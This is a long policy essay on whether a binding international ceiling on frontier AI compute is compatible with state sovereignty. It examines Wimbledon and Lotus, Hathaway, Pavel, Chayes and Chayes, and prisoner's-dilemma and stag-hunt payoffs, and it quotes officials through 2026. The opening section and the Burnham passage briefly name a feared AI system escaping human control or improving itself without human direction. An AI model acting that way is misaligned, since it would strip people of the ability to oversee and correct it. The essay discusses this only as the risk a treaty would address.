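# Reciprocity and regime membership as replies to sovereignty objections against binding limits on frontier AI

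## What is the sovereignty objection to a binding AI limit, and what are the replies?

An international limit on frontier AI would be an agreement among states to keep the most capable general-purpose AI systems below an agreed level of danger. No such agreement was in force in December 2026. Supporters point to harms that would cross borders, such as a system escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. The sovereignty objection, made by the United States government and some foreign policy writers, is that a state should refuse such a limit because accepting it would mean giving up authority that belongs to the state. American senators raised the same objection in 1919 against joining the League of Nations.

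A binding AI treaty would ideally set a tolerable risk level, meaning a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe that AI development may impose. Nobody can yet measure that chance, so negotiators would probably settle for a technical limit as a proxy. For example, they might limit the computation used to train a model (to fit it to data, which takes enormous computing power). Anyone in a member state who wanted to use more than, say, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would first need international inspectors to approve their safety plan. Members would have to lower the limit as developers learned to get more out of the same computation. Each member would need to pass a law binding its own companies and armed forces, keep a register of the data centres large enough to exceed the limit, open them to inspectors, and do without systems it could otherwise have built. In return, every other member would make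 the same promises.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2025 in support of international "red lines" against unacceptable AI risks, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He added that any agreement must be verifiable, since countries may not trust each other, and that researchers were working on software and hardware for verification.

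### Three meanings of sovereignty

People on both sides of the debate use "sovereignty" to mean three different things. Legal independence is a state's exclusive and legitimate right to make rules for its territory. Freedom of action is the range of things it may do without breaking an obligation. Control over outcomes is its ability to get the results it wants, given what other states do. Stewart Patrick's *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017), a study of the American debate, calls these authority, autonomy and influence. It draws them as the corners of a triangle because a state can often get more of one only by giving up some of another.

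The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example of such a trade. By joining, the United States gave up a whole class of weapons and lost freedom of action. Patrick argues that it kept its legal independence, because it chose to join, and gained control over outcomes, because it could not have held back the spread of these weapons alone. Patrick calls such a deal a "sovereignty bargain" and thinks the United States should make more of them but rarely hand over actual authority.

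Whether the invented AI treaty would be a bargain in this sense depends on its drafting. A fixed ceiling, written into the text and ratified by each member's legislature, limits a state's freedom of action and little else. But inspectors who can approve or block an American company's training run hold some rule-making authority, and a body that can lower the ceiling by majority vote holds more. A state also gains control over outcomes only if the other members keep the rule.

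### The objection in its main forms

Critics usually make one of three complaints: that outsiders would decide, that the rule would bind their own country but not its rivals, or that consent once given is hard to take back. McBride and Thierer (2025) develop the first two at length in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, written for Lawfare, a website on national security law. They argue that because the United States leads in AI and the lead is part of its national security, Americans should judge any agreement by its effect on that lead. They conclude that dialogue on AI safety is wise but that binding constraints would be "foolish".

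Critics who object to outsiders deciding a country's AI rules ask who would define "safe" or "fair". They cite research in which people in the same country disagreed about what an aligned model looks like (one whose behaviour fits human intentions and values), and they expect more disagreement between nations with different traditions. They also worry that a rule limiting what an AI system can do may limit speech and access to knowledge. The First Amendment protects Americans against such control by their own government, but other countries might press the United States to surrender part of that protection in advance. This is a good argument against a treaty about values. It has much less force against a ceiling on computation, because negotiators need no shared idea of fairness to set one, but it still applies wherever the treaty leaves a committee to interpret a word like "safe".

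McBride and Thierer argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, that illiberal states will never be bound, and that nobody could catch those that cheat. Nuclear inspectors could watch for components that were scarce, costly or hard to move. AI inspectors would need deep access to models, datasets and code, which governments and companies would refuse to give. AI companies had already refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access. They note that China refused to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. If the United States kept its word under these conditions, its rivals would catch up or pull ahead.

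The verification objection is the serious one, and its strength depends partly on what the treaty limits. Counting chips and large data centres is closer to nuclear inspection than judging whether a model is aligned is. But McBride and Thierer expect training to get cheaper, which would make the counting harder. Their objection about cheating is weaker than they suggest. A government that caught a rival breaking the treaty could stop complying too, so the real risk is cheating that goes unnoticed, along with whatever ground a state loses before it reacts. They also give little weight to the danger itself, citing research that AI is unlikely to bring new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. A reader who rates the danger higher could accept most of their essay and still want a treaty.

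Another sovereignty objection is that a state would find it hard to leave a binding agreement. McBride and Thierer do not make this argument, but Patrick recounts that Henry Cabot Lodge, the Senate majority leader, made it about the League of Nations in a public debate in Boston in March 1919. Lodge complained that the draft Covenant had "no provisions for withdrawal or termination" and would submit the country to the votes of others, with no recourse except to break a treaty. The final Covenant let members leave on two years' notice, but the Senate still rejected it. Patrick's reply to the general worry is that the United States can always renounce a treaty, though perhaps with drawbacks. With AI, the drawback might be unusual, because a state that had held back for five years could leave at once and still need years to rebuild the teams, chips and know-how it had gone without.

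### What governments have said

Official American statements take the same position with less argument. At the Security Council meeting where Bengio also spoke, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said of AI governance, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," according to the United Nations transcript. He said the better path lay in, among other things, "the independence and sovereignty of nations", and listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. He repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

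In June Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, offered other governments a new definition of sovereignty. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that a country has "innovation sovereignty" if it can "contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs". The policy then reached the G20, the group of large economies that the United States chairs in 2026. Ahead of the December summit in Miami, a White House official said the government would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

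President Trump gave the most recent statement on 19 November 2026, telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). SI is short for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. In the same speech, he granted that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

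These officials are defending different things. Kratsios objected to international bodies, which is a point about legal independence. Helberg's definition concerns what a country can achieve, which is closer to control over outcomes. Trump, whose sentence covers almost any restriction, was defending freedom of action. The difference matters for treaty design because a pact in which each government enforces the same ceiling at home, with no central authority, would fall outside Kratsios's wording but probably not Trump's. American officials also accept some international dealings on AI. In September 2026 the White House agreed with China to open a channel for AI incidents, as reported in Dominican Republic Post's *China, US to open AI ‘communication channel’ after summit, White House says* (2026).

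China's government presents itself as a supporter of global rules. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the UN should play "a central role in global AI governance" and that AI must remain under human control. He cited as a guide the Global Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had launched that month. Its first principle is sovereign equality, the doctrine that every state has the same legal standing whatever its size or power. A year later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Chinese officials still did not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi again called for human control at the Shenzhen talks.

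Ma did not offer to accept a ceiling and named no limit on China's own frontier systems. Ma wanted norms "based on broad consensus", a procedure that could let China hold up a rule it disliked, and criticized the building of "high fences around a small yard", a slogan associated with American export controls on chips. Sovereign equality in this usage means equal access to the technology and an equal voice in the rules, and a state can claim both while still racing to develop more advanced AI.

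Governments with no frontier developers of their own tended to see AI built by others as the threat to sovereignty. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the Council for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding so much power. Algeria's foreign minister put sovereignty first among the concerns that UN talks on AI must address. Russia's representative instead doubted that the Council was the right forum and complained that Western states were over-represented on it, so the complaint about outsiders also came from a rival of the United States.

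The newest initiative is British. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
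- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement contains no numerical ceiling and does not describe the compact as legally binding. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the principles were meant to start a conversation and that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham's case also turns the sovereignty objection around by suggesting that a government can lose control over outcomes without signing any agreement. The Prime Minister said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" and described the danger as AI that improves itself without human direction.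 Bengio had similarly warned the Security Council against ceding "our collective human and national sovereignty to companies or the models they deploy".

### Two games and one table

Much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about what happens when one state holds back and another does not. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a compact way to write these guesses down. In this example, two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their frontier AI or to race. The numbers are invented scores for how well each state fares, with A's score first.

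| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects questioned separately by police. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer sentences than if both had kept silent.

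Trust does not change A's best choice. Suppose A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*. Restraint then gives A an average payoff of 3*p*, and racing gives 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is larger for every *p*, so A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain. McBride and Thierer see the situation roughly this way when they warn that other nations would exploit American restraint.

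If a lone racer gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a race to build AI far beyond human ability could end in disaster for the winner too, A's best response to restraint is restraint (3 against 2), while its best response to racing is still racing (1 against 0). The game now has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone: both restrain, or both race. This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint gives A 3*p* on average and racing gives 1 + *p*, so A should restrain if *p* is above one half. If the lone racer's score is *T*, and *T* is below 3, A should restrain if *p* is above 1/(4 − *T*), which is about 91 per cent when *T* is 2.9. If *T* is above 3, A does better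 by racing however much it trusts B.

Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that competition between the United States and China is a stag hunt. They say a true race needs a prize that only one side can enjoy, whereas anyone can run an AI model that its maker has released openly. In their account, the stag is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes and partly the commercial gain from shared development. The argument holds for the use of existing models, but it applies less to the power that may come from having the best system first, which two rivals cannot both have. The main question is therefore whether a lone racer would score above or below 3, which depends on how dangerous frontier AI is to its own maker and how much a lead in it is worth.

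### The four replies

One reply to the objection is that binding restraint can leave a state with more control over its future. In the bottom right of the table, both states keep full freedom of action and each gets only 1. If both bind themselves, each gives up an option but gets 3. International lawyers add that making a treaty is itself a use of sovereignty.

A more radical reply is that sovereignty today consists largely in belonging to international regimes, which are the treaties, rules, bodies and shared expectations that govern areas of international relations. A state that stays outside them remains formally independent but loses its say in matters that affect it.

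The remaining two replies address the complaint about rivals. States can make their commitments conditional, for instance through a minimum participation threshold, under which the treaty takes effect only once enough states, or the ones that matter most, have joined. If the duty to restrain also lapses when a rival races, a state that notices in time scores 1 rather than 0. Members can also restrict trade with a state for staying outside the treaty or breaking it. A trade measure that took 3 points from the lone racer would cut its score from 5 to 2 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

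All of these replies are based on absolute gain, meaning what each state gets for itself. Some governments may care only about relative gain, meaning their position compared with one rival. In the table, racing alone puts such a government 5 points ahead. It sees no value in an agreement, whose entire benefit is to move both states from 1 point each under mutual racing to 3 each under mutual restraint, because the two are level either way.

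## How can a binding promise leave a state freer?

Suppose for now that each state cares only about how well it fares itself, and not about its position against a rival. The claim that a binding limit can leave such a state freer rests on four premises:

1. A state that agrees to a limit is using its sovereignty and keeps it.
2. A state's control over outcomes depends on what other states are free to do, as well as on what it is free to do itself.
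3. When every state is free to race towards more dangerous AI, each has less control over outcomes than it would have if a treaty restrained them all.
4. A state can get its rivals' promise only by giving its own.

If all four hold, a limit can leave a state with its legal independence intact, less freedom of action and more control over outcomes.

### A steamship at the Kiel Canal

Lawyers usually cite the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923) for the claim that agreeing to a limit is a use of sovereignty. In March 1921 the Wimbledon, an English steamship chartered by a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia and had banned the transit of arms to either side, so the director of canal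 traffic turned the ship away. It waited while diplomats argued, then went through the Danish straits instead, losing thirteen days in all. Britain, France, Italy and Japan took Germany to the Court, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of every nation at peace with it. Germany argued that a neutral's right to stop arms shipments was an essential part of its sovereignty, which it "neither could nor intended to renounce by anticipation", in the Court's summary. Some opponents of an AI treaty similarly argue that certain powers are too basic for any government to sign away. The Court rejected Germany's argument, with three judges dissenting. It granted that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but declined to call that an abandonment of sovereignty because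 "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". It ordered Germany to pay France about 140,000 francs, plus interest, for the charterers' losses.

The judges also accepted that a court should read a clause limiting sovereignty narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, but never against its plain words. Read this way, a vague duty to keep AI "safe" would require rather little of a government, while a numerical ceiling on computation would apply as written.

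Wimbledon is an awkward precedent, however, because Germany had hardly chosen the obligation. It had lost the First World War and signed terms that the victors had drafted, under threat of renewed fighting. The judges wrote of the "contractual obligations which she entered into at Versailles" and did not discuss the pressure. Modern law is stricter, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. The Court stated its principle for treaties in general, so the principle does not depend on how Germany came to sign. But Article 380 bound Germany alone, so the case is not evidence about whether mutual promises make states freer.

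Some scholars think the Court avoided the problem instead of solving it. According to *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a paper on the case, the judges "managed to circumvent" the tension between sovereignty and binding rules by making treaty-making an attribute of sovereignty. If a state is equally sovereign whether it refuses a treaty or is bound by a dense web of them, the word no longer distinguishes much, and *What Use for Sovereignty Today* concludes that it has lost much of its meaning. Rabkin, in *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty*, recounts that in 1994 Louis Henkin, then president of the American Society of International Law, wanted polite society to banish the word. Ten years later, when a new government was about to take over in Iraq, diplomats were using it constantly.

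This criticism is right that Wimbledon settles little. The judgment rebuts the claim that a state loses its legal independence by signing a treaty, but it doesn't help a senator decide whether to support a particular treaty, because entering a disastrous treaty is as much an exercise of sovereignty as entering a good one.

Four years later, in the Lotus case, the same Court gave consent an even larger role. France and Turkey were in dispute after two of their ships collided on the high seas. The Court held that the rules of law binding on states "emanate from their own free will", and that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Oona Hathaway, an American law professor, takes this principle as a reason to worry less about treaties, while Carmen Pavel, a political theorist in London, thinks it leaves every state less secure.

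### Consent that a state can take back

Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, replies to American scholars called the New Sovereigntists, who feared treaties were moving power from elected lawmakers to distant officials. Her subject is delegation, which Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define broadly as states giving an international body the authority to decide or act. Hathaway thinks agreements without delegation, such as a bare promise to stay below a fixed ceiling, probably reduce sovereignty little or not at all.

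She treats sovereignty as a bundle of four properties. A sovereign state has authority to govern, meaning it can make rules for people. Its authority is supreme, so nobody can appeal to anything higher. It is independent, so no outsider can impose a duty on it. And its authority is territorial, covering a defined area. The New Sovereigntists object that a state loses its independence when it delegates authority, because other people's decisions then bind it.

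Hathaway replies that the state agreed to delegate authority and, more importantly, can nearly always withdraw, as a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can. Outsiders control the state only as long as it lets them, which in her view is not control "in any meaningful sense". She therefore sees delegation as one more way for a government to exercise its authority.

Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, add that there is little delegation to worry about. Among the examples critics usually cite, they found only two conspicuous delegations, to the European Union and the UN Security Council. Most of the rest were narrow or highly technical. This is reassuring about treaties in general but less so about AI, because an inspectorate that could veto the most valuable projects of the largest technology companies would be another exception. Bradley and Kelley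 consider delegations on security particularly burdensome because they concern the preservation of the state itself. They also note that the same pledge can burden two states very differently. The Dominican Republic and Iran may accept identical restrictions on nuclear weapons, but only one of them might otherwise have built any. A ceiling on frontier AI would similarly constrain the United States and China heavily and most other members hardly at all.

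Hathaway admits that consent does not remove every conflict with sovereignty, and she discusses four that remain. One is that particular politicians, rather than the state as a whole, give the consent. In the United States, the president and two thirds of the Senate can make a treaty without the House of Representatives, and some executive agreements bypass Congress entirely. Politicians may use such agreements to get policies they could not pass at home. Hathaway cites research finding that governments were more likely to seek agreements with the International Monetary Fund when more domestic actors could block legislation. She proposes that international agreements go through both houses by majority vote, like ordinary laws. An AI treaty would come close to this anyway if each member had to pass a law before its companies were bound.

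Preferences also change. A treaty signed by one government binds the next, even after a revolution, and Hathaway counts 261 entirely new national constitutions since 1960. She concedes that binding successors is much of the point of a treaty. Neighbours who settle a border can withdraw their troops and build there only because each expects the other to respect it in future. If governments could not commit their successors, she writes, agreements would be "nearly useless". She therefore asks for a right to withdraw but accepts that using it may have serious consequences.

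Hathaway thinks the most important source of tension may be authority that grows beyond what states meant to grant. Her main example is the European Court of Justice, which ruled that European law overrides national law and that individuals can enforce it in national courts, although the founding treaty provided for neither. Bradley and Kelley give an American example. In the 1960s the United States let the International Court of Justice settle disputes over a treaty on consular relations, which mostly concerned matters such as consular immunity. From the late 1990s the court applied one of the treaty's clauses to death-penalty cases involving foreigners, and the United States eventually withdrew from the court's jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty.

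Hathaway replies that when governments set up a body to make future decisions, they usually know it will make some they didn't expect, and often want it to adapt. They can attach conditions, renegotiate or leave. She notes that under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, two thirds of the members can tighten the controls on a chemical for everyone, including those who voted against. An AI treaty would probably need a similar rule to keep lowering its ceiling on computation as training becomes more efficient. Negotiators could reduce the risk of surprises by writing a formula for the ceiling into the text, but somebody would still have to measure the gains in efficiency.

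The last difficulty is unequal power. When Commodore Matthew Perry sailed four American warships into Tokyo Bay in the 1850s to open Japan to trade, the Japanese did not freely consent to the treaty that followed. Hathaway contrasts this with Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement. She argues that Mexico's consent was real even if, as the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues, it joined because an earlier deal between Canada and the United States had made staying out worse. Mexico had no right to stop its neighbours from trading with each other. Her test is whether the stronger side threatens to leave the weaker one worse off than it ought to be. The test is sensible, but states must first agree on what each is entitled to. Two governments that disagree about whether a country has a right to buy advanced chips will also disagree about whether refusing to sell them is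 coercion.

### Why other states' freedom matters

None of this shows that being bound makes a state better off. That conclusion depends on the argument's second and third premises, which concern what other states are free to do. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, defends both premises in general terms, without discussing AI.

She begins with the value of sovereignty, arguing that a state's autonomy matters only because it lets citizens govern themselves and lets governments protect them. Autonomy is also relational, meaning that it depends on how others treat the state. A border, for example, protects nobody until the neighbours recognize it. If every state has unlimited freedom to act, each is exposed to invasion, pollution and bullying by the others, which makes its sovereignty less secure.

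Her example of consent going wrong is a fishing dispute. Canada had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but it withdrew that acceptance for disputes over fisheries enforcement in the North Atlantic. Two days later it passed a law letting it board Spanish and Portuguese vessels in international waters. Canada used its freedom to withdraw consent, and Spain lost both the security of its right to sail there and an impartial court in which to complain.

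Pavel takes the structure of her argument from Immanuel Kant, who asked why people without a government would need one. Kant answered that even well-meaning people would face three problems. They would disagree about what their rights covered, and nobody could settle the matter (indeterminacy). The stronger might impose their own reading without authority, and the others could rightly resist (unilateralism). And nobody would have to respect his neighbours' property without some assurance that they would respect his (assurance). Pavel finds the same problems among states.

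The problems of indeterminacy, unilateralism and assurance fit frontier AI quite well. Governments have never agreed whether sovereignty includes a right to build systems that might cause a catastrophe abroad, or a right not to be exposed to one, so what the right covers is indeterminate. A government that hosts frontier developers decides alone how much danger people in other countries must live with, which is unilateralism even if nobody intends it. The assurance problem is the one two states face in the stag hunt.

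Kant's solution was a state with public laws. Pavel wants shared rules on the basic rights and duties of states, but not a world state. No state could opt out of these rules, and international courts would enforce them. She points to the ozone treaties, which every state has ratified and with which compliance is nearly perfect, and to the European Union, whose 27 members remain separate states. These examples show that common rules can work without a world government. They are weaker evidence about rules on a technology that governments regard as central to their military power, for the reason Bradley and Kelley give about security.

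She also considers the complaint that such rules are paternalistic because they override a government's judgment of its own people's interests. She replies that paternalism means restricting someone for their own good, whereas these rules stop states from harming one another. For AI, this reply works against a government that wants to take its own risks, as long as those risks cross borders. It would not justify an international rule on, say, how a country uses chatbots in its own schools.

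Pavel would therefore limit the role of consent. She adopts the legal scholar An Hertogen's criticism of the usual reading of Lotus, which is that requiring each state's express consent lets a state veto any rule that would make it answer for the harm it causes others. Pavel proposes a new version of the Vienna Convention. A UN body of legal experts would draft it, and states would negotiate and adopt it. At first it would bind only the states that signed it, but with enough time and signatures it would become customary law and bind all states. It would list subjects on which states decide by majority or supermajority, including climate change, the use of force and shared resources such as the deep seabed.

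Pavel answers the objection that this is too radical by noting that international law also changed radically from 1945 to 1949, with the UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions, but that change took a world war. A more serious objection is that consent protects weak states from strong ones. She replies that it protects them badly, citing threats to restrict the access of Brazil, India and others to American markets unless they accepted new WTO rules on intellectual property. This shows that weak states need more than a right to refuse, but not that they would be safer without one.

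Pavel's reply to the worry about majority voting is more careful. She agrees that majorities can oppress minorities, and says that states must first have firm basic rights, as citizens do under a good constitution. She adds that majority rule already works in the International Whaling Commission and under the Montreal Protocol. But powerful states would have to accept the rights and the courts before majority voting became safe, and Pavel describes at length how the permanent members of the Security Council avoid such courts. States also joined both the Commission and the Protocol by consent.

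### Losing an option and gaining control

The prisoner's dilemma table makes the third and fourth premises more exact. Each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

One way to measure a state's control over outcomes is the score it can guarantee itself whatever the other state does. With no treaty, A can guarantee itself 1 by racing. If both states keep a treaty that rules out racing, A has one option instead of two, but its guaranteed score rises to 3. A loses the chance to score 5 by racing while B restrains itself, but B had no reason to restrain itself without a treaty, so in practice A would have scored only 1 by racing.

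Hathaway explains the benefit with the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and still get home. She connects it with Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from interference, and positive liberty, the freedom to achieve one's ends. The story is only partly apt. Ulysses needed protection from his own later weakness, and tying himself up was enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A alone ties its hands, B races, and A falls from 1 to 0. A gains from the ropes on B, and its own ropes are the price it pays for them. This is Hathaway's third and most important kind of benefit, overcoming what economists call a collective-action problem. (Her other two are projecting a state's values abroad, and coordination on matters such as flight paths and road signs.)

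The story fits the assurance game better. A lone racer scores 2 in that game, so B does best to restrain itself once it is sure that A will. If A can bind itself alone, visibly and permanently, B will follow, and A will score 3 without a promise from B. So the fourth premise, that a state must exchange its promise for its rival's, is needed in the prisoner's dilemma but not strictly in the assurance game. But few governments would risk assuming they are in an assurance game, and a treaty that binds both states works in either game.

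B may break its promise. Suppose that A keeps its own, that B does the same with probability *q*, and that both would race without a treaty. Signing then gives A an average payoff of 3*q*, compared with 1 for not signing, so A should sign if *q* is above one third. In the original game, racing was A's better choice however much it trusted B, because A's choice had no effect on B's. Here, B's promise depends on A's. Each state would still gain by cheating unnoticed after signing, so something beyond the promise, such as inspection, has to make *q* high.

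### How strict, how permanent and by whose vote?

The table assumes a limit worth 3 to each side, but a real limit could be worth less. If *R* is a state's score when everyone keeps the treaty, signing is worth *qR*, and the state should sign only if *qR* is above 1. A ceiling so low that members forgo useful medicines and scientific tools might bring *R* down to 1.5, and *q* would then have to exceed two thirds. If *R* is below 1, no amount of trust makes the treaty worthwhile. A ceiling set too high also lowers *R*, since members pay for inspections and still face most of the danger. The autonomy argument therefore shows that some mutual restraint can be worth having, but someone who accepts it can still reject a particular treaty. Guzman and Landsidle take a similar view of delegation, which they think people can judge only case by case.

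An international body could do its job well and still harm a member. If every state must agree to a change, normally only changes that leave no state worse off will pass. A body that can decide by itself may choose whatever brings the largest total gain, even when some states lose. Hathaway notes in a footnote Berlin's related worry about positive liberty, that people who claim to know someone's true goals may feel entitled to ignore his actual wishes. An AI agency would be doing this if it overruled a government in the name of that government's real long-term interests.

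Hathaway's defence has a more specific weakness. She says that states keep their sovereignty because they can leave, but mutual restraint is worth most when leaving is hard. If either state could withdraw overnight and start racing, each would have the same options as before the treaty. Both would probably race and end up back at 1. Hathaway concedes most of this when she remarks that agreements would be nearly useless if governments could not bind their successors. Her compromise, a right of exit that is difficult to use, seems to me right in principle, and notice periods are one way to achieve it. But each step that makes a treaty more useful by making exit harder also weakens her reason for calling it harmless to sovereignty.

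With frontier AI, the right to leave would also be least useful to the members that had complied most fully. They would need years to rebuild, while a government that had secretly kept a large research team could leave and be ahead within months.

Pavel avoids the problem of exit by giving up the principle that states may always refuse, which is what the objectors fear. Jesse Helms, then a senior American senator, told the Security Council in 2000 that Americans saw the UN trying to become "the central authority of a new international order", as Guzman and Landsidle record. The Trump administration has raised a similar objection to "centralized control" of AI. A government persuaded by Hathaway that treaties are safe because they rest on consent would have good reason to be alarmed by Pavel's plan, under which a treaty it never signed could bind it.

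Pavel herself says, however, that one can accept her diagnosis without her remedy. A state's sovereignty can depend on other states' restraint even if the only legitimate way to obtain that restraint is to ask for it. If the United States and China both agreed to a ceiling, each could gain control over outcomes without any majority imposing a rule on either. But if one of them refused, Hathaway's principle of consent would protect the refusal, and the other would have to choose between restraining itself alone and racing.

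## What does it mean to say that sovereignty is membership in regimes?

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under-secretary of the US Air Force, argued that sovereignty now consists in "membership in reasonably good standing" in the regimes that make up international life, rather than in a state's freedom to act independently. On this view, a government could have every right to refuse a treaty and still lose sovereignty by refusing. They laid the groundwork in *On Compliance* (1993) and published the full thesis in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). Perez quotes their definition in *Who Killed Sovereignty* (1996), a review of the book.

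The reasoning starts from interdependence. A government needs other governments to accept its aircraft, honour its patents and warn it of epidemics, and they mostly do these things through regimes. A state outside the regimes often has to live with rules that others wrote.

The argument from mutual restraint, which Hathaway and Pavel defend in different ways, concerns safety from what other states do. Chayes and Chayes are more concerned with status and voice. A state has status when other governments treat it as one whose word counts, and voice when it shares in making and interpreting the rules. Suppose an AI treaty takes effect without Brazil, which has no frontier developer. Brazil would still enjoy most of the extra safety, but it would have no say when the members decided whether several linked training runs count as one, or who may inspect a data centre.

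### Compliance without sanctions

Chayes and Chayes also use the thesis to explain why states keep their promises. *The New Sovereignty* proposes a "managerial" model, in which members get one another to comply mainly by talking, and most of the pressure comes from their wish to remain in good standing. People who want a treaty to work usually ask for military or economic sanctions, but the book rejects this "enforcement" model because sanctions are costly, hard to organize and rare.

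Chayes and Chayes base their model on the assumption that states generally tend to comply with treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, or the opposite view that states break treaties whenever doing so serves their interests. They see no way, for example, to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They prefer their assumption because it is more useful to people who draft and run treaties, and they find it plausible for several reasons. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule instead of reconsidering every month whether to comply. Governments seldom sign treaties that go against their interests, and long negotiations can change what they take their interests to be. Many officials also feel bound by treaties. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty forbidding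 it, the United States would have made some limited military or political response, but the same system built in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have damaged relations between the two countries generally.

On this account most violations are not deliberate. The text may be ambiguous, a government may lack the capacity to keep its promise, or the change may need more time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of ozone-destroying chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. An AI treaty would have similar trouble, because small states may not have the staff to find large data centres, and engineers will disagree about what counts as a single training run.

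The remedy is a routine in which other members ask the suspected state to justify its conduct, then review its explanation in public and in private. They clarify the rule if it was unclear and offer money or expertise if the state lacked either. This gradually removes the state's excuses until it must either comply or openly flout its obligation, which Chayes and Chayes call "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state".

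Their main example is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. This one was about 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border and pointed north-east across Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. After years of argument, sometimes between the most senior officials, it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, but it tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, so the Soviet government risked losing that progress as well as its reputation.

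Other cases are just as mixed. In 1989 Japan could lawfully have opted out of a new ban on the ivory trade, but its environment chief said it accepted the ban "to avoid isolation in the international community". Japan also wanted to host the next conference of the treaty's members, and the United States had hinted at trade sanctions. Years of appeals to Japan over whaling achieved little until the United States threatened sanctions. Japan clearly cared about its standing, but these cases cannot show that this concern would have been enough on its own.

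North Korea is a harder test, though Perez records that Chayes and Chayes cited it as proof that even a hermit state could not completely resist pressure from a regime. In March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspect sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice hours before it was due to take effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its existing reactors, but in return the United States promised to arrange new ones with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

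Chayes and Chayes do not expect perfect compliance. Most American communities tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit, and treaties can survive a good deal of similar noncompliance. The acceptable level of compliance, they add, depends on how much members rely on one another, and they would expect it to be higher for security treaties. It would have to be higher still for an AI ceiling if a single secret project could cause a catastrophe or give its owner a lasting lead.

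### Are the promises too easy?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make the best-known attack on the managerial model in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They accept that compliance is high, but argue that this is because states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They imagine a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make about the same number of mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, though her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, so a low rate of violations does not show how they would cope with a difficult one.

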